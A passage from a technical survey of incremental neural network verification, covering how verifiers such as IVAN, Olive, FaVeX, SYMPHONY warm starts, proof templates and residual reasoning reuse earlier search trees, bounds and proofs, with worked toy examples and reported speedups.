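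This result is partly luck. IVAN's pseudocode replaces a removed split with the one directly below it, without checking the replacement's score. If it had checked, IVAN would also have removed the split on neuron 1, and the search would have needed a fourth call to restore it.

### When a small update keeps the tree intact

Ugare and colleagues prove that plain reuse works for small enough changes to the last layer. Let m be the smallest margin by which the old leaves prove the property, and let C be the vector of coefficients that defines the property. Let η be the greatest length of any vector that the relaxation allows into the last layer. If the matrix of weight changes has a Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) of at most

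m / (‖C‖·η)

then the same leaves prove the property on the updated network.

The weight changes can move the last layer's output by at most their norm times η. Multiplying this by ‖C‖ gives an upper bound on the effect on the property. If that bound is no larger than the margin, the existing proof still holds.

The argument also applies to nodes that the old search failed to close. If a node's bound missed the threshold by enough, it still misses after a small update. When this is true throughout the old search, a new search from scratch rebuilds the same tree, and plain reuse reduces n calls to exactly (n + 1)/2.

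For the example at ε = 0.9, the worst leaf has a bound of 2.25, so m is 0.25. The three neurons' outputs can be at most 1.8, 1.8 and 0.9, but the first two can't both reach 1.8. The longest possible output vector has length √(1.8² + 0.9²), or about 2.01. Since ‖C‖ is 1 here, the old leaves close again for any change to the output weights with a norm below about 0.124.

The theorem therefore covers an increase in neuron 3's weight from 0.5 to 0.62, but the leaves close for any weight up to about 0.77, because increasing this one weight has less effect than the worst possible change of the same size. In a deep network, η comes from a relaxation over many layers and may be far too large, so the permitted change could be tiny. Quantization also changes every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover. For such updates, the case for reuse depends on experiments.

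### What IVAN saves in practice

Ugare and colleagues quantized the weights of five image classifiers, with 512 to 9,508 neurons each, to 16-bit and 8-bit integers. Their baseline computed each bound with a linear program. Each cell below gives the speedup in total time, first for 16-bit and then for 8-bit weights, counting only queries that the baseline solved.

| Network | Old tree alone | Adjusted splitting rule alone | Full IVAN |
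|---|---|---|---|
| FCN-MNIST | 2.51, 1.07 | 2.71, 1.64 | 4.43, 2.02 |
| CONV-MNIST | 1.62, 1.27 | 2.15, 1.34 | 3.09, 1.71 |
| CONV-CIFAR | 1.02, 1.08 | 1.57, 1.53 | 2.52, 1.78 |
| CONV-CIFAR-WIDE | 1.43, 0.75 | 1.51, 1.62 | 1.87, 1.53 |
| CONV-CIFAR-DEEP | 1.64, 1.15 | 2.29, 1.13 | 3.21, 1.25 |

The paper reports a geometric mean speedup of 2.4 for these classifiers. The ten figures for full IVAN have a geometric mean of about 2.2, so the published average probably weights the queries differently. The mean is about 1.3 for the old tree alone and 1.7 for the adjusted rule alone. Knowing which splits worked therefore gave a larger speedup than skipping the inner nodes, and the two together did better than either alone in nine of the ten tests.

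On ACAS Xu, where the baseline splits the input region, the geometric mean speedup was 3.8. Total time fell by a factor of 9.5 with 16-bit weights and 3.1 with 8-bit weights. The 16-bit trees had 285 nodes on average, so reusing them could save much more work than on the image classifiers, where most queries needed only a few calls.

#### Speedups above 2

Reusing an unchanged tree can at most halve the number of calls. Full IVAN can save more because removing a split may delete a whole subtree, as in the toy network, where the number of calls drops from nine to three. But reusing the old tree alone also reached a speedup of 2.51 on one test, which halving the calls can't explain.

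There are several possible reasons. The splitting rule depends on the weights, so a search from scratch may build a larger tree for the updated network than for the original. On a SAT query, searching from a leaf deep in the old tree may find a counterexample sooner. Time per call can also vary because linear programs near the leaves have fewer ambiguous neurons to relax. The ablation doesn't separate these effects.

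The largest speedup was 43-fold, on a single FCN-MNIST query with 16-bit weights. A search from scratch took 345 calls and 75.54 seconds, while IVAN took 14 calls and 1.73 seconds. Plain reuse of a 345-node tree would have needed 173 calls, so nearly all of the gain came from removing splits. Calls fell by a factor of 25, and the rest of the speedup came from less time per call.

This query accounts for more than half of the time that IVAN saved on its network, and without it the speedup would be about 2.7 instead of 4.4. Of the 100 queries, 83 had a speedup below 1.2, and IVAN solved all of them in 16 seconds combined. A user with many easy queries would notice little difference, but a few hard ones can take up most of the total time.

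#### Larger changes to the weights

Reuse can also slow the verifier down. With 8-bit weights on CONV-CIFAR-WIDE, starting from the old tree took a third longer than starting from scratch. Ugare and colleagues also changed every weight at random by 2%, 5% or 10%. At 2%, IVAN was 1.29 to 1.97 times as fast as the baseline. At 5%, its speed ranged from 0.57 to 1.57 times the baseline's, and at 10% it was slower than the baseline on four of the five networks.

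According to the paper, even the 2% change alters the network more than practical updates usually do. The results still suggest a limit on how long a tree stays useful. If a team fine-tunes a network many times, the tree from the first version may eventually do more harm than good, and the verifier should then save a new one.

### Choosing which old leaves to visit first

As in a search from scratch, the order in which the verifier visits leaves matters mainly for SAT queries, because it must close every leaf to answer UNSAT. At ε = 1.1 in the example, the verifier closes three ¬r3 leaves before the fourth call finds a counterexample. It could have chosen a better order using the bounds from ε = 0.9, which were 1.80 for the ¬r3 leaves and 2.25 for the r3 leaves, much closer to the threshold of 2.5. If the verifier starts with any r3 leaf, it finds a counterexample in one call.

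*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Olive, a tool that orders the old subproblems by their estimated likelihood of containing a counterexample. ABONN and Oliva use the same idea when they search from scratch. Olive, however, can rank subproblems before it makes any calls on the updated network, because the saved tree already contains their old bounds.

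A worked example on the project's website, *Network and specficiation*, compares the tools on a small SAT query. Branch and bound from an empty tree takes six calls and IVAN takes three. Olive finds the counterexample on its first call, at a leaf that is as deep as the others but has the smallest old margin.

The greedy version of Olive always takes the highest-ranked leaf, so it can be slow to find a counterexample after an update. A leaf with a comfortable margin on the old network may contain the only counterexample on the new one, and the greedy version would reach it late. A second version therefore treats the choice of leaf as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a player divides a limited number of attempts between options that have worked well and options that remain uncertain. It mostly follows the ranking but sometimes tries less promising subproblems.

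Zhang and colleagues tested Olive on 1,445 queries about 15 networks for handwritten digits and small color images. They report that it clearly outperformed IVAN on SAT queries and performed about the same on UNSAT ones, as we would expect from the argument about order. An adversarial attack on the updated network, or running an old counterexample through it once, would settle some SAT queries before the verifier visits any leaf, so the practical benefit depends on how many still need a tree.

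### Saving leaves between explanation queries

FaVeX, De Palma and colleagues' explanation program, applies a simplified form of IVAN's method to many queries on one network. Each feature that passes its test enlarges the region for the next query, so the verifier can't use Elsaleh and colleagues' conflict inheritance, but it can still safely reuse the old splits.

After each query, FaVeX saves the phases of every leaf, including leaves that were still open when the verifier found a counterexample. The next query starts from this list. FaVeX discards the whole list if it contains more than a set number of leaves, but doesn't score or remove individual splits. If a query for a single feature times out, FaVeX starts the next one from an empty tree, because the old leaves would probably lead to another timeout. If a query for a group of features times out, FaVeX goes back to the leaves from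 the query before that one.

This last precaution also avoids an error in the published pseudocode. When time runs out, the pseudocode has already taken one subproblem off the list and doesn't save it or put it back. The saved leaves then no longer cover every case, so a later query that started from them could wrongly return UNSAT. The implementation, as De Palma and colleagues describe it, never inherits leaves from a query that timed out.

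The table below shows how saving leaves affects a program that tests features in groups. Times are per-image averages over 100 images for FC-50x2, 10 for CNN-3 and 3 for CNN-7.

| Network | Neurons | Dataset | Without saved leaves (s) | With saved leaves (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FC-50x2 | 100 | Traffic signs | 476.55 | 275.47 |
| FC-50x2 | 100 | CIFAR-10 | 197.55 | 110.91 |
| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | MNIST | 1,026.67 | 1,040.82 |
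| CNN-3 | about 25,000 | CIFAR-10 | 1,367.25 | 1,374.40 |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | MNIST | 9,165.06 | 9,116.13 |
| CNN-7 | about 230,000 | CIFAR-10 | 8,284.12 | 8,231.01 |

On the small network, the speedups of 1.73 and 1.78 are close to the limit for plain reuse. That could be a coincidence, because FaVeX bounds up to 2,000 subproblems at once on a GPU. From an empty tree, the 11-call search would take four rounds of GPU work, one for each level, while the six leaves would fit in one round, so the limit on calls doesn't apply to GPU time.

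Saved leaves made almost no difference on the convolutional networks. De Palma and colleagues suggest that with so many neurons, a split that helps one query is unlikely to help the next. Timeouts may also contribute, because FaVeX never passes on the leaves of an unfinished search, and the verifier may have done most of its splitting in those searches.

Old trees can be too fine on real networks as well. On CNN-3 with MNIST, full FaVeX took 613 seconds per image when it kept at most 25 leaves and 786 seconds with no limit. On FC-50x2 with traffic signs, however, it took 41 seconds with a limit of 25 and 29 seconds with a limit of 500. The best limit depends on the network, so De Palma and colleagues tune it on separate images.

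#### Reusing the end point of an attack

Saved leaves account for only part of FaVeX's speed. On FC-50x2, FaVeX is faster than the program that tests features in groups without reuse, by a factor of 14 to 16 on traffic signs and CIFAR-10 and a factor of three on MNIST, where it saves no leaves. Most of that gain comes from reusing the point where the last search for a counterexample ended.

This point is the input that came closest to changing the predicted class. FaVeX keeps the point's values for the features that were already free and varies only the newly freed ones, starting from 128 points in parallel. Adding this attack cut the average time from 275 to 55 seconds on traffic signs and from 111 to 25 seconds on CIFAR-10. It also helped for both convolutional networks on MNIST, where reusing saved leaves had not.

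#### Keeping closed leaves closed

FaVeX bounds every saved leaf again, which is necessary when the region has grown. But when a group of features fails and the program tries half of it, the new region lies inside the old one. Leaves that were already closed stay closed, so the verifier could skip them and resume only the open ones.

At ε = 1.1, the simple search, which tests a candidate only when every phase is fixed, stops with four closed leaves and two open ones, (r3, ¬r1, r2) and (r3, r1). At ε = 0.9, bounding all six leaves again takes eight calls, because (r3, r1) has to be split once more. Resuming only the two open leaves takes four calls, compared with seven when inheriting conflicts and 11 when starting from an empty tree.

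Resuming works best if the earlier search made good splits. If it made bad ones, the open leaves may be scattered across many branches, and the verifier can't reorganize them without discarding some closed leaves. With stored conflicts, it can build a different tree. A verifier could store both the tree and the conflicts, and resume the old tree only when few of its leaves are open.

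## Reusing solver state, bounds and partial proofs

Trees and conflicts record which cases a verifier split and which it ruled out. A search also produces numerical values, such as the multipliers used to compute each bound and the range of values at each layer. A verifier can sometimes reuse these to replace a bounding call with a little arithmetic, or to stop the call partway through the network, even when the new query isn't a refinement of the old one.

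### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) can represent a ReLU network exactly. The encoder gives each ambiguous neuron a whole-number variable s, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is inactive. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, its output f must satisfy

f ≥ 0, f ≥ z, f ≤ u·s, f ≤ z − l·(1 − s)

With s = 1, the second and fourth constraints force f = z. With s = 0, the first and third force f = 0. This is the big-M method, named for its constants (here u and −l), which are large enough never to exclude a value that can actually occur.

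If the solver lets s take any value between 0 and 1, the last two constraints allow f to rise to u(z − l)/(u − l), the upper line of the triangle relaxation. A MILP solver that branches on s = 0 and s = 1 therefore runs the same kind of search as a verifier that splits on phases and bounds each node with a linear program.

Limits l and u computed for a larger radius remain safe at a smaller one, but they can loosen the bound. In the example network, keeping the limits for ε = 1.1 at ε = 0.9 gives a root bound of 3.60 instead of 3.15. Keeping the limits for ε = 0.9 at ε = 1.1 is unsafe because they cap neuron 3's output at 0.9, which excludes the real counterexample (1.1, 0, 1.1).

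### Old multipliers and new constants

Suppose the linear program at a node maximizes c·x subject to Ax ≤ b. The constraint matrix A holds the coefficients and the right-hand side b holds the constants. Besides the maximum, the solver finds a nonnegative multiplier for each constraint. Together the multipliers form a vector λ with λA = c, so every allowed x satisfies

c·x = λAx ≤ λb

This makes λb an upper bound. The condition λA = c doesn't involve b, so if the right-hand side changes to d, the same multipliers give a valid bound λd, though it may not be the tightest.

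The argument extends to a whole tree. Every allowed point of the new problem lies in some leaf, so the weakest of the leaves' updated bounds holds for the whole problem. Bosman and colleagues take this result from a 2006 paper by Ralphs and Güzelsoy and state it for minimization, where the multipliers give lower bounds and the weakest is the smallest. Their formula takes the minimum over all nodes, but it should use only the leaves, because including the root would lose any improvement from splitting.

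Take the 5-call tree that splits neuron 1 and then neuron 2, with the neuron limits computed for ε = 1.0 and kept fixed. The multipliers found at ε = 0.9 give each leaf a bound that depends on ε:

| Leaf | Bound on y | At ε = 0.9 | At ε = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¬r1 | 1.25ε + 1.25 | 2.375 | 2.4375 |
| r1, ¬r2 | 2.25ε + 0.25 | 2.275 | 2.3875 |
| r1, r2 | 2.25ε + 0.25 | 2.275 | 2.3875 |

All three stay below 2.5 at ε = 0.95, so the old tree proves the new property without solving a linear program. The formulas give the same result for every radius below 1.0. Because the region has grown, the verifier can't reuse the old conflicts without rechecking them, but the multipliers let it do so with very little computation.

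This argument no longer holds if the matrix changes. If an update raises neuron 3's output weight from 0.5 to 0.8, the old multipliers still give 2.25 at ε = 0.9 for the leaf where all three neurons are active, but the true maximum there is now 2.52. The verifier can correct the bound by adding the missing 0.3·x3, which is at most 0.27. In a deep network this correction may be large, and recomputing the bound may work better.

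Cutting planes need the same care. Bosman and colleagues write that a solver can reuse its pool of cuts for a different right-hand side, but warn that cuts may fail when the radius grows. In the example, the cut ReLU(z1) + ReLU(z2) ≤ x1 + 0.9 holds at ε = 0.9 but fails at ε = 1.1, where it excludes (1.1, 0, 1.1) because the left side is 2.2 and the right side is 2.0.

### What each kind of change alters

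| Change | Right-hand side | Constraint matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | Input limits | Unchanged only if the neuron limits stay fixed |
| Image | Input limits | Neuron limits, and the output constraints if the correct label differs |
| Network | Biases | Weights and neuron limits |

Changing the radius can change the constraint matrix as well as the input limits, although Bosman and colleagues treat it as changing the input limits alone. The network's equations stay the same, but their encoder uses each variable's upper limit as its big-M constant. If those limits depend on the radius, the matrix changes and the old multipliers no longer guarantee a bound. An update that changes only biases leaves the matrix unchanged, provided the old neuron limits are still wide enough.

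### Warm starts in SYMPHONY

Bosman and colleagues tested warm starts with SYMPHONY, an open-source MILP solver that can save its search tree and cuts and start again from them. Commercial solvers also support warm starts, but their makers don't document what the solvers reuse. The tests used ten images of handwritten digits and three small fully connected networks, with radii from 0.001 to 0.4 and a limit of one hour per query. Starting from scratch, SYMPHONY proved 285 of 798 queries UNSAT, found counterexamples for 36 and timed out on 474.

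The researchers then paired a solved query, the source, with a target query and compared the target's time with and without a warm start. In the table, "faster" and "slower" are numbers of pairs, and the times are averages.

| Change, source → target | Network | Pairs | From scratch (s) | Warm start (s) | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | mnist-net | 968 | 538 | 16 | 786 | 9 |
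| Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | 256x2 | 648 | 730 | 83 | 564 | 12 |
| Radius, UNSAT → UNSAT | 256x4 | 164 | 503 | 21 | 94 | 2 |
| Radius, SAT → SAT | 256x2 | 120 | 142 | 731 | 4 | 116 |
| Radius, UNSAT → timeout | mnist-net | 30 | 3,600 | 877 | 30 | 0 |
| Radius, UNSAT → timeout | 256x4 | 140 | 3,600 | 341 | 140 | 0 |
| Radius, SAT → timeout | 256x2 | 21 | 3,600 | 512 | 21 | 0 |
| Image | mnist-net | 79 | 1,333 | 218 | 36 | 12 |
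| Image | 256x2 | 113 | 1,635 | 295 | 88 | 16 |
| Image | 256x4 | 39 | 1,804 | 65 | 26 | 2 |
| Network | 256x4 | 133 | 978 | 350 | 54 | 43 |

The drop from 538 to 16 seconds is a speedup of about 34 times. Restarting from an unchanged tree can at most halve the number of bounding calls, so it can't explain this speedup by itself. Updated dual bounds could, because the solver has almost nothing left to do when they still prove the property.

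The result's usefulness depends on which radius was solved first. The paper lists the smaller radius first for UNSAT pairs and the larger first for SAT pairs. If the first radius listed is the source, the source's answer doesn't settle the target query. But the paper explains the SAT slowdown by saying that starting from a smaller radius doesn't help. If the SAT sources had the smaller radius, their counterexamples also lie within the larger one and already answered all 120 targets, so the solver spent an average of 731 seconds on queries it didn't need to run.

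The paper also doesn't state whether the warm-start times include solving the source query. They almost certainly don't, since 16 seconds is far less than SYMPHONY usually needed for one of these queries. Leaving that time out is fair in a radius search, which needs the source query's answer anyway. But if an easy query is solved only to help with a hard one, its solving time should be added to the warm-start time.

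I would put less weight on the rows for timeouts.

The method pairs each of the 474 timeouts with the nearest solved radius, but these rows contain only 191 pairs, all of which SYMPHONY solved. The table therefore probably leaves out warm starts that timed out again. The paper's conclusion reports 300 solved timeouts and 301 slower cases out of 1,128, but the table's rows add up to 255 and 212 out of 2,455. A further 69 pairs ended in solver errors.

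The averages for UNSAT pairs also count some queries many times. Bosman and colleagues use every pair of safe radii for an image. If the smaller radius is the source, a radius with ten safe radii below it is a target ten times, and the slow queries near the true robustness radius influence the average most.

The gains across networks are the hardest to explain. The three networks have different structures, so a saved split on a numbered variable refers to an unrelated neuron in the new network. Such a split is harmless, but there is no obvious reason for it to help. Bosman and colleagues attribute the 64% reduction largely to solving queries that had timed out, but the 12 such queries can account for at most about half of the time saved. Perhaps SYMPHONY benefits from starting with many small subproblems, whichever they are. Old bounds or cuts that no longer hold could also make a search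 end early with a wrong answer. Comparing the warm-started answers with those of another verifier would rule this out, but the paper doesn't describe such a comparison.

Bosman and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline isn't state of the art. It uses neither adversarial attacks nor bound propagation, and it timed out on 59% of queries about small digit classifiers. When the encoder finds no upper limit for a variable, it uses 100, which is safe only if the variable never exceeds 100. A leading verifier has tighter bounds and smaller trees, so reuse would save it less work, and a 97% reduction in SYMPHONY is weak evidence of how much α,β-CROWN would gain.

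Constraint solvers can also reuse work when verifying other architectures, such as graph neural networks, which take graphs as input. Bosman and colleagues cite Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska (2026), who use incremental constraint solving to avoid solving each of these problems from scratch. In general, a solver can safely keep what it has derived as long as each new step only adds constraints.

### Proof templates

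Incomplete verifiers can reuse part of a proof without any search tree. DeepZ, for example, works forward from the input region, computing for each layer a set that contains every value the layer can produce. If the last set contains no bad output, the property holds.

*Proof Transfer for Neural Network Verification* (2021) introduced templates, the stored sets used in proof sharing. A template splits a proof at a middle layer. The remaining layers never produce a bad output from any value in the template, so the verifier can stop once a new query's set at that layer lies inside the template. Cheng and Yan use the same reasoning when they check new values against stored layer ranges.

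According to *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, verifiers build a template by finding the largest input box they can prove safe, taking the set it produces at the middle layer and enlarging that set for as long as the proof still works. They usually store the template as a box with one range per neuron, because comparing two boxes is very fast.

In the example network at ε = 0.5, the three neurons' outputs are at most 1, 1 and 0.5, which gives y ≤ 2.25. The verifier can raise the first two limits to 1.1, since y is still at most 2.45. Suppose a second query lets x1 range over [−1.1, 1.1] and x3 over [−0.4, 0.4], with x2 fixed at 0. The outputs are then at most 1.1, 1.1 and 0.4, which are within the template's limits, so the template proves the property. Neither input region contains the other, so neither query refines the other, but their values overlap enough at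 the middle layer for the template to cover both. The saving is trivial here because only one sum remains after that layer, but in a deep network it could be most of the work.

The 2021 paper builds templates either while verifying other properties of the same network or in advance from a dataset. It reports that templates can speed up proofs for small changes to all pixels at once, for geometric changes such as rotation, and for patches, where an attacker can change every pixel in a small square. One image can produce hundreds of patch or geometric queries, so a template has many chances to match.

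#### Templates for approximated networks

When quantization or pruning changes the later layers, the verifier must recheck an old template on the new layers before using it. This can still save time, because one pass through the changed layers covers every later query that matches the template. *Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, which transfers templates in this setting and made DeepZ up to 4.1 times as fast in tests covering patches, rotation, brightening and changes to a limited number of pixels. The same three researchers later worked on IVAN, which reuses search trees after similar updates.

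#### When templates pay off

Let L be the number of layers, k the layer with the template and ρ the share of queries that match. If every layer takes about the same time, *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* gives the speedup as

1 / (1 + overhead − ρ·(L − k)/L)

where the overhead is the time spent building and comparing templates, as a share of the time without them. With seven layers, a template at layer 3 and no overhead, the speedup is 2.33 if every query matches and 1.4 if half do. If none match, the overhead makes the verifier slower.

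A template at an early layer skips more layers but matches fewer queries. The study attributes this to differences in which neurons are ambiguous from query to query. A template that covers many queries has to contain every neuron that is ambiguous in any of them, and if these differ a lot, the template becomes too loose to prove anything. The set of ambiguous neurons tends to vary less in later layers.

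The study ran 750,000 queries per network, each allowing an attacker to change a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image. With the fixed policy from earlier work, one template at layers 2 and 3, verification ranged from 1.91 times as fast as without templates to 14% slower. On a digit classifier trained against attacks, the policy's templates matched 0.5% of queries and slowed DeepZ by 9%. The study's tool, FastCert, first samples 200 queries per image to decide whether to use templates and, if so, how many and at which layers. On the same classifier, its templates matched 88.7% of queries and verification was 1.17 times as fast as without templates. Across all tests, FastCert was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy.

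These gains are mostly on queries that don't need a search tree. The verifier proves a template with the same kind of relaxation it would apply to the query, so if a query fits inside a template, the verifier could usually have proved it directly.

Bosman and colleagues describe mini-batch verification, in which Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen (2025) process queries with similar radii together. If several queries have the same bad outputs and a verifier proves that a region containing all of their regions is safe, the refinement lemma settles every query. A counterexample in the joint region may lie outside every individual region, so it may not settle any of them.

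### Conflicts from a smaller network

A solver normally has to recheck a conflict when the weights change. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, avoid this for pairs of networks built so that one network's outputs are always at least as high as the other's.

Such pairs arise in abstraction and refinement. The verifier merges neurons to get a smaller network whose output is never lower than the original's. If outputs above a threshold are bad and the small network's output never exceeds it, the original's doesn't either. If the verifier finds a counterexample for the small network that isn't one for the original, it splits a merged neuron back into two and tries again. Without residual reasoning, it discards the information from the first search before starting the second.

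Suppose two neurons receive 2p − 3q and p − q, where p and q are outputs of earlier ReLUs and so never negative. If raising either neuron's value raises the network's output, the merged neuron takes the larger weight for each input and receives 2p − q. Suppose the verifier proves that the small network can't produce a bad output while the merged neuron is active. Any input that gave the refined network a bad output with both neurons active would also activate the merged neuron and give the small network a bad output. The proof rules out such inputs, so the search on the refined network can start with the clause ¬r1 ∨ ¬r2, meaning that at least one of the two neurons is inactive.

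The argument seems to support a stronger result than the published theorem. Because p and q can't be negative, 2p − q is at least as large as either original value, so the merged neuron is active whenever either original neuron is. The verifier could then rule out r1 and r2 separately, which removes three of the four phase combinations instead of one.

The clause is valid only if the two searches have made matching splits in the same and earlier layers. In later layers, the search must also have already fixed every neuron that raises the output as active and every neuron that lowers it as inactive. The verifier checks these conditions before it uses a clause, and they probably limit how often clauses apply.

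Elboher and colleagues added the method to Marabou and ran 1,080 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of two hours each. Timeouts fell from 125 with abstraction and refinement alone to 102. The new version was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences under five seconds as ties. The average number of search states fell by 21.5%, from 7.2 to 5.6, and the extra bookkeeping took 82 of 885 seconds on average. The experiment didn't include Marabou without abstraction, so it shows that remembering conflicts helps abstraction and refinement, but not that the combination outperforms an ordinary search.

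Elsaleh and colleagues write that no earlier work had reused lemmas across several runs of a complete branch-and-bound verifier. This claim seems too broad, since residual reasoning did so in the same verifier four years earlier. However, it passed conflicts from one network to another rather than between queries on one network.
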